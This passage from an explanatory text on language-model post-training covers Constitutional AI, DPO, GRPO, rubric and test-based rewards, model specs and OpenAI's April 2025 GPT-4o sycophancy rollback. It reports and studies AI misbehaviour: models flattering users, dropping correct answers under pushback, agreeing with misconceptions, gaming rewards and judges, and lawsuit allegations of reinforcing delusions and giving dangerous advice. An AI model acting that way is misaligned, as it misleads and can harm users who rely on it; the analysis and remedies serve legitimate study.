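Eight months later, in another Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the people who judged harm with a model that applied 16 short written principles. They wanted to use fewer human labels, eliminate evasive refusals and make the goals of training easier to inspect. When a model is trained on tens of thousands of private comparisons, people cannot tell what it has learned to value. Publishing the comparisons would not help much, because nobody can summarise their combined effect.

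Training had two stages. In the first, a model already trained to be helpful answered a prompt designed to elicit harm, criticised its own answer under a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. In one example, the model recommended an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and then advised against hacking. The researchers repeated this process four times for each of 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers.

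In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and an AI critic chose between them by answering a multiple-choice question. One principle, for example, was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The reward model was trained to match the critic's probabilities. If the critic gave response A 70% and response B 30%, the target was a 70% preference for A. This worked much better than rounding the target to 100%.

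When the critic reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100%, and policies trained on them became extreme. The researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so even a very confident choice changed the scores only a little.

After that, training followed the ordinary RLHF loop. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied over 40% of the labels. The helpful model that wrote and revised the first answers had also been trained on human preferences.

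Labelers compared 24 versions of the models in conversation, making 10,274 judgements of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness. They found the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. The AI-feedback models were almost never evasive and usually explained their objections.

This does not show that an AI critic judges harm better than people do. The human labels came from the earlier project, whose instructions favored evasive answers. For the new tests, the researchers told labelers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The experiment did not compare the AI labels, made under new principles, with human labels made under new instructions.

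Other results suggest that the details of the principles mattered less than one might expect. Using more principles made the revised answers more varied but did not improve their harmlessness scores. The written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised their answers almost as well without them. Over-optimisation also occurred here, as policies trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

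### Direct preference optimization

PPO takes a lot of computation and memory, because the policy has to generate text throughout training while the starting model, the reward model and the value function are also held in memory. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a developer can train the policy directly on comparisons, using only the policy and the starting model.

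The derivation begins with the same objective as before, the average of r − β × log(p / p₀). As Ziegler and colleagues had noted, the policy that maximises it is

p = p₀ × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀ × exp(r / β) over every possible response to the prompt, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r = β × log(p / p₀) + β × log Z

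Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because there are far too many possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Responses A and B answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and it cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β × log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − β × log(p(B) / p₀(B))

DPO puts this difference into the usual loss, −log P(the chosen response is preferred to the other), and adjusts the policy to reduce that loss. The log-ratio replaces the reward model's score. DPO can leave out Z because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

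Suppose a labeler preferred A to B, and β is 0.1:

| Response | Log-probability under the starting model | Log-probability under the current policy | Log-ratio | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | −50 | −48 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | −45 | −48 | −3 | −0.3 |

The gap is 0.5, so the policy's implied probability that the labeler prefers A is 62%, and the loss is 0.47. The next training step makes A more likely and B less likely, with a weight of 0.38, the probability given to the wrong choice. The current policy is equally likely to produce either response, but A has the higher implied reward because A has become more likely since the start and B less likely.

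The weight shrinks as the policy learns to rank a pair of responses correctly, so training doesn't keep widening the gap between them at full strength. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weight.

### When DPO matches PPO and when it trails

DPO did better than PPO in the first results. Rafailov and colleagues trained 6-billion-parameter models on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57% of the time. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither model had trained on.

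The evidence from dialogue was weaker. Using Anthropic's comparisons, the researchers found no settings at which a publicly available PPO model did better than the pretrained 2.8-billion-parameter model they had started DPO training from. They used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

A year later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, with PPO beating DPO on every task tested, from dialogue to competitive programming. They attributed this partly to better PPO settings, including large batches and a reference model slowly updated toward the policy. Weak PPO baselines may therefore explain some of DPO's early success.

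They also identified a weakness in DPO. Suppose the starting model produces A and B half the time each and never produces C, and the only comparison prefers A to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as long as the policy never produces B, so a policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time fits the data perfectly, even though nobody has judged C. The policy that best satisfies PPO's objective never produces C, because the KL penalty rules out anything the starting model never produces.

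Real language models give almost every response some small probability, so the example is extreme. But in a toy experiment with eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 11% to 23% even though no comparison included it. DPO trains only on the recorded pairs, while PPO generates its own responses during training and applies the penalty to them.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods on the same data and found a modest gap. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on reasoning, 2.9 higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

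Much of DPO's disadvantage seems to come from training on old responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often the current policy wrote new responses. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems. For ordinary user requests, a reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair.

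| Training | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, all responses written before training | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, responses from a policy updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, responses from the latest policy | 58.7% | 83.1% |

The second column uses a version of GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length. With a different judge, win rates were lower but the broad pattern was the same. On mathematics, it was enough to update the policy that writes the responses once every 100 steps, so many computers can generate text in parallel without waiting for each training step.

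New responses need new judgements, and people can't supply them at every step, so the best versions of DPO bring back a reward model or another automatic score. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) argues that the explicit reward model is a key reason why repeated DPO works better. Zhang's alternative trains a reward model, then transfers its predictions to the policy without repeated rounds. It performed about as well as repeated DPO and cut training time by about 42%. In the Llama experiments, however, the fixed and refreshed versions used the same source of scores, so fresh responses must also help.

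### Group relative policy optimization

GRPO keeps the reward and the repeated sampling but drops PPO's value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced it as a way to train models on mathematics with fewer computing resources. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO uses their average score in place of the value function's estimate.

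Suppose a reward model gives four responses scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.255. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

| Response | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 |

A capped update like PPO's then makes the tokens of A more likely and those of C and D less likely. B's score was exactly average, so it has no effect. Lambert explains that dropping the value function removes one of three large sets of weights from memory, leaving the policy and the starting model. However, GRPO usually needs many more responses per prompt. It also normally puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

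Because of the division by the standard deviation, scores of 0.59, 0.55, 0.54 and 0.52 would give exactly the same advantages as scores ten times as far apart, even though the smaller differences might be noise. Lanchantin and colleagues only subtracted the average. They also left out the original method's adjustment for response length, which earlier work had found to bias training. Their version of GRPO performed about as well as DPO with fresh responses on mathematics and somewhat worse on AlpacaEval, where it scored 75.2%. The choice between these two algorithms seems to matter less than whether the responses are fresh.

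### Verifiable rewards

GRPO can use scores from any source. In mathematics, the reward can be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then needs no comparisons, reward model or human critic, although people usually still write the problems and the reference answers. For code, unit tests can supply the reward.

If one of four answers is correct, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If three are correct, each gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A rare success or a rare mistake therefore has the largest effect. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Similarly, when Lanchantin and colleagues trained with DPO on mathematics, they had to skip roughly half the problems in each batch because a DPO pair needs one right answer and one wrong one.

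Their checking program had to treat 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. They left out proofs, which a program can't check by matching answers, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. They also removed computer-generated problems because some of the reference answers might be wrong. A reward model can wrongly favour an answer for its style, whereas a reward based on checking answers fails mainly when the reference answer is wrong or a model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

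Assistants need to do well on both kinds of task, so Lanchantin and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems and open-ended user requests in the same batches. The program scored the mathematics answers, and the reward model scored the responses to requests. Mixed training gave better average results than training on either kind alone, and better results on open-ended requests than training only on those.

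### Rubrics for open-ended work

Most requests have no single correct answer, but people can often list what a good answer should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write a separate rubric for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion has a weight and belongs to one of four categories:

- Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, without which the answer is invalid.
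- Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness.
- Optional criteria cover style or extra depth.
- Pitfalls are common mistakes or omissions.

A simple way to turn a rubric into a reward is to add up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divide by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a medical question has an essential criterion worth 5 (advise emergency care), an important one worth 3 (explain why) and an optional one worth 1 (keep it short). An answer gets 6/9, or 0.67, if it meets only the first and third criteria, and 4/9, or 0.44, if it meets only the second and third. An AI critic usually decides which criteria an answer meets, and GRPO can then use the scores as rewards.

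Rubrics resemble the principles in *Constitutional AI*, but each rubric is specific to one question and can score a single answer without comparing it to another. Rubrics also make it easier to see why an answer scored badly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes them as both a complement to verifiable rewards and a substitute for them. Checking only the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and some researchers now use rubrics to penalise false steps in mathematics. The survey also cites work in which a mix of verifiable rewards and rubrics did better than either alone.

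How well a rubric works depends on its criteria and on the model that applies them. In the rubric dropout experiments, a weaker AI judge's scores kept rising after a stronger judge's scores had begun to fall. Splitting response quality into smaller questions makes it easier to judge, but training can still reward responses that satisfy the judge instead of the user.

### Where people remain in the pipeline

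Developers still usually apply supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequence the dominant way to adapt a general model to a field such as medicine. People no longer have to write the examples for fine-tuning, and a stronger model often generates them.

Chen and colleagues tried to do without the supervised stage, because imitation can make a model's answers less varied and so leave reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to choose from. Reinforcement learning alone starts slowly, since a weak model rarely produces an answer worth rewarding. Their method therefore adds a stronger model's answer to the group that GRPO compares, but only while that answer scores higher than the best answer from the model being trained. With 20,000 training samples, the method scored 67.2 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, compared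 with 64.5 for supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and 59.8 for reinforcement learning alone.

Human judgement enters these pipelines at several points. People still compare responses to train reward models for open-ended requests. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the reward model as a way to rely less on annotators. People also write reference answers and principles, which can influence far more training than any single comparison. These studies mostly concern open models, so they can't show how much the leading commercial assistants are still trained on human comparisons.

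Anthropic has given written principles a larger role since 2022. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a much more detailed document that explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. Anthropic calls the constitution a crucial part of training and says its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

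OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised it around five values. OpenAI wants models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and transparent, support human agency and act with care. OpenAI's reason was that more capable models face situations their instructions do not cover and have to use judgement.

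The first three values roughly correspond to the helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness that InstructGPT's labelers looked for. Human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes considering everyone affected and doing work that people can rely on. InstructGPT's labelers had no rules for whose instructions take priority, but the Spec sets them out, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the developers' limits.

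As a standard for judging outputs, the Spec is clearer about goals than about hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the updated version close to the previous one in substance and criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers. Labelers and AI critics need guidance most when two values conflict, so obvious examples are a serious shortcoming if they are meant to teach judgement. Developers around the world now publish such documents, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write them.

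The Spec also states aims rather than describing the reward. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and said it was exploring new training methods, with results to follow.

The update drops most of the detailed rules about style and lets style adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a firmer default. A user can ask the model to argue from a given perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because the user seems to favor it. Training on users' approval can work against that default, because people may reward an answer for agreeing with them.

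## User ratings as a reward in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

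*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Agreement alone doesn't qualify, since a model should agree with a user who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, though not with one who says it is Sydney. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for a correction, a qualification or some resistance.

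### What the update changed

For each GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. The rewards reflected whether responses were correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users liked them.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users can give responses. Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper who had since left OpenAI, said this was the first time the company had added such a reward. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes him as saying that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

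OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief, response A corrects it and response B agrees with it. With invented scores and weights, the total reward might look like this:

| Response | Primary reward | User-rating reward | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 50% and 50% |
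|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (corrects) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| B (agrees) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Both responses keep the same scores, but the second set of weights trains the model to agree. OpenAI did not publish its real weights, what made up its primary reward, or how it turned clicks into a score. It also did not report a version of the update trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed to the problem is uncertain.

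### Why OpenAI released it

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before release. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model, and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each model before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Despite their concerns, OpenAI released the model because users had responded well. It later called this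 the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied on much the same kind of judgement as the new reward. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up should do well when users rate it, whether or not its answers are better. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 about evaluating a model with the same labelers who trained it, and here users both supplied training ratings and judged the result. The expert testers provided a more independent check.

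### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

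In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give experts' impressions more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

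### How optimisation amplifies a slight preference

A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons can also push a policy towards agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees in 20% of its responses and corrects the user in the rest. When raters compare an agreeing response with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing responses then score higher by

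log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.2

The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2 / β), where β is the penalty's coefficient:

| Policy | Multiplier on the odds | Responses that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 20% |
| β = 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| β = 0.05 | 55 | 93% |
| β = 0.02 | about 23,000 | over 99.9% |

The policy learns to produce whichever response scores higher, so a slight majority of raters preferring agreement can lead it to agree with users almost all the time. The example is simplified because it gives all agreeing responses the same score.

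Training can also reduce sycophancy. By the same calculation, if raters chose the correction 55% of the time, training with β = 0.1 would cut agreement from 20% to 3%. The result also depends on the starting model. If it agreed only 0.1% of the time, the original 55% preference for agreement would raise this to 0.7% at β = 0.1.

The strength of raters' preferences also matters. Suppose raters choose agreement over correction 55% of the time in nine of ten equally common pairs, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average log-odds of choosing agreement is then −0.11, so corrections get the higher average score even though raters narrowly prefer agreement in most pairs.

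This can happen even when the reward model has no errors, unlike ordinary reward over-optimisation. In the example, the reward model predicts the raters' preferences perfectly, so more comparisons from the same raters would not help.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling then made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

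### Evidence from 2023

Researchers had found sycophancy in commercial assistants well before the GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues tested two Claude models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found the same four habits in all of them:

- They gave a poem, argument or mathematical solution more positive feedback if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- They gave up correct answers when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
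- They were less accurate when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The largest drop was 27%, for Llama 2.
- They discussed famous poems as the work of whichever poet the user named, although they could identify the real author when asked.

The researchers tested whether human preferences contributed by analyzing 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic collected in 2022. GPT-4 described the differences within each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A regression model used these features to predict which response the labeler had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

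Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a labeler's choice. However, no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and labelers also favoured truthful responses. The bias is small, but the 55% in the worked example was only five points from an even split.

The team also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the agreeing response was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction was so brief. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also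 preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Using this reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against it, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to the sycophancy too.

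### How much comes from preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The table averages their results across the three models:

| Measure of sycophancy | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
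|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect on advice. Pretrained models gave in under pressure more often than the finished ones. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase late in training was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, and came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

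This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, and it wasn't the main one in these models. But larger models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy could have come indirectly from human preferences. The three models also learned from curated comparisons using DPO or a related method, which is quite different from rewarding a model for users' clicks. GPT-4o changed suddenly with a single round of post-training, and OpenAI restored a more balanced model by reversing it.

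The source of the preferences seems to matter a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI judge to examine three collections of human comparisons. For each, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable:

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
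| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Part of the overall gap is harmless, because people reasonably prefer a response that agrees with a valid claim. The last column is more worrying, because Chatbot Arena's voters, who are the most like ChatGPT's users, had by far the strongest preference for agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The datasets differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so the gap can't be attributed to the voters alone.

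### Users compared with hired labelers

Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, ChatGPT users have no instructions for rating answers and no researcher to ask, so a thumbs-up could mean that the answer was correct, quick or kind. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but the rating doesn't show what.

Users also choose whether to rate a response. Suppose 1,000 users receive a response that corrects them, and 700 find it useful while 300 find it annoying. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second rate it accordingly, OpenAI receives 7 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Only 19% of the ratings are positive, although 70% of the users found the response useful. Hired labelers have to judge responses to whatever prompts they receive, so their data avoids this distortion.

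Users have an important advantage over labelers because they know what their questions meant, while labelers often had to guess. But users also have an interest in the answer, particularly when it concerns their own work, relationships or beliefs. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that reward models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer the response that shares it. Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote their own prompts but showed much less of the bias on invalid moral claims, perhaps because they were only playing the part of a user.

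Users rate a response before they know how its advice turned out. Someone whom ChatGPT encourages to send an angry message may press thumbs-up at once and regret sending the message the next day. OpenAI's plan to give weight to long-term satisfaction addresses this problem, but it is harder to measure that satisfaction and trace it to a particular response.

### Effects on users and the state lawsuits

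Users may like sycophantic responses and still be worse off. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models made people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the model. In other studies they cite, such models misled beginners solving problems, and made people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. But users do not always reward flattery. Shapira and colleagues cite evidence that people find systems that rarely challenge a mistaken premise less trustworthy.

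On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so the complaints are not eight independent investigations.

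These claims remain allegations. The claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose goes well beyond the company's own accounts of April 2025, which describe the sycophancy as unintended. In response to the suits, OpenAI said that no system can be perfect, that it protects younger users better than many other AI products do, and that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

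### Remedies

One of the easiest remedies is to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. This made the Claude 2 reward model consistently select less sycophantic responses, but it still did much worse than a judge that always preferred truthful ones. On the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the responses selected by such a judge would have been sycophantic, compared with about 75% for the unmodified reward model.

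Another approach subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the worked example this penalty is 0.2, which cancels the agreeing responses' advantage and keeps agreement at 20%. They did not train a model this way, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because people often imply their beliefs rather than state them. A policy could also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

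Replacing human raters with an AI critic helps only if the critic's criteria are sound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small Llama model on each rubric with GRPO. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views", although nobody had asked for agreement. Models trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause trouble, and among 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The result is therefore evidence of a problem with careless rubrics more than with AI critics in general.

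Developers can also address sycophancy outside training. After the rollback, OpenAI promised more personalisation, meaning that users could choose how ChatGPT behaves. But personal information in the prompt can encourage sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers suggest summarising such profiles differently, or leaving them out when a question calls for factual correction. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

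## Code generation with human preferences, written criticism and tests

People can judge a chatbot's answer only by reading it, but they can also judge a program by running it. For example, a developer can write unit tests that check a function for adding up prices against lists with known totals. A computer can use such tests to check millions of programs without a human critic, so code is a good way to study whether training still needs people.

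Tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. They don't show whether code is easy to read, does what the user had in mind, or produces a web page that looks good. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) describes two programs that calculate Fibonacci numbers and both earn full reward from the tests, although one may be better code. A simple recursive program makes about 2.7 million function calls to find the 30th Fibonacci number, while a loop needs about 30 steps.

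### Written criticism turned into repairs

A comparison shows a model which program is better but not why. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) asked people to explain what was wrong with a program and how to fix it. They used CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, and a public set of 974 short Python tasks, each with three unit tests. The model tried each task 30 times and never solved 321 of them.

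For these tasks, hired workers chose a failed program that looked easy to correct, described the fault and repaired it with as few edits as possible. One program was meant to add the three smallest positive numbers in a list but added the three smallest numbers of any kind. The worker wrote that the program had to ignore negative numbers and zero.

Training then had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a copy of the model to repair code, using 44 failed programs with their criticism and human repairs.
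2. The repair model received failed programs and human criticism for 128 other tasks, and wrote 30 repairs for each.
3. Unit tests picked out the repairs that worked. There was at least one for 78 of the tasks.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on one working repair for each of these 78 tasks.

They compared the result with other training data on 100 new tasks:

| Training data | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
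|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26% |
| The solutions supplied with the tasks | 22% |
| Criticism and repairs by an InstructGPT model | 19–25% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| The repair model's programs, based on human criticism | 36% |

The ten-point gain over the original model is large for 78 training examples. The three-point lead over human repairs is too small to mean much on a test of this size. The supplied solutions may have done badly because some were unlike anything the model would write, whereas the repairs stayed close to its own code.

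Each usable sample took a worker 27 minutes on average and cost $23, so the 195 the team collected cost about $4,500. Chen and colleagues count 122 pieces of feedback in the training process, but leave out the 50 tasks for which the repair model never produced a working program. Even with those tasks included, the method used far less human feedback than the summarising project, which used tens of thousands of comparisons.

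Human criticism of code was more useful than InstructGPT's. It averaged 69 words, compared with 24 for InstructGPT, and covered more bugs per program. InstructGPT's criticism sometimes included praise for broken code. But InstructGPT was a 2022 model, and the researchers expected the gap to shrink as models improved.

More recently, developers have also used written feedback within reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes in *Introducing Composer 2.5* how it trained its coding model in 2026. In one task, a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, so a single bad call hardly affects the final reward. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a short hint listing the available tools and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities at that point. It then trains the model to make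 the same change without the hint. Cursor does not say whether people write these hints.

### Rewards from unit tests

Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, removed the human critic altogether. Their team at the software company Salesforce trained a 770-million-parameter model with a reward that depended on what happened when a computer ran each program:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
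| It crashes when the tests run | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

Early in training almost every program fails, so training on these rewards alone would mostly make whatever the model writes less likely. Le and colleagues therefore subtracted the reward of a baseline, the program the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. If the baseline doesn't compile and a sampled program runs but fails a test, the sampled program gets −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7, and training makes it more likely even though it is wrong. If the baseline passes every test, the same program gets −0.3 − 1.0 = −1.3. In the team's tests, leaving out the baseline hurt performance more than any other change to the reward.

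A second problem is that the reward applies equally to every token, even though one misplaced space can make a whole Python program fail. The researchers trained another network to predict which of the four results a program would get, and used its predictions to weight tokens differently. They call this network a critic, but it learns only from test results, so it doesn't measure readability or intent.

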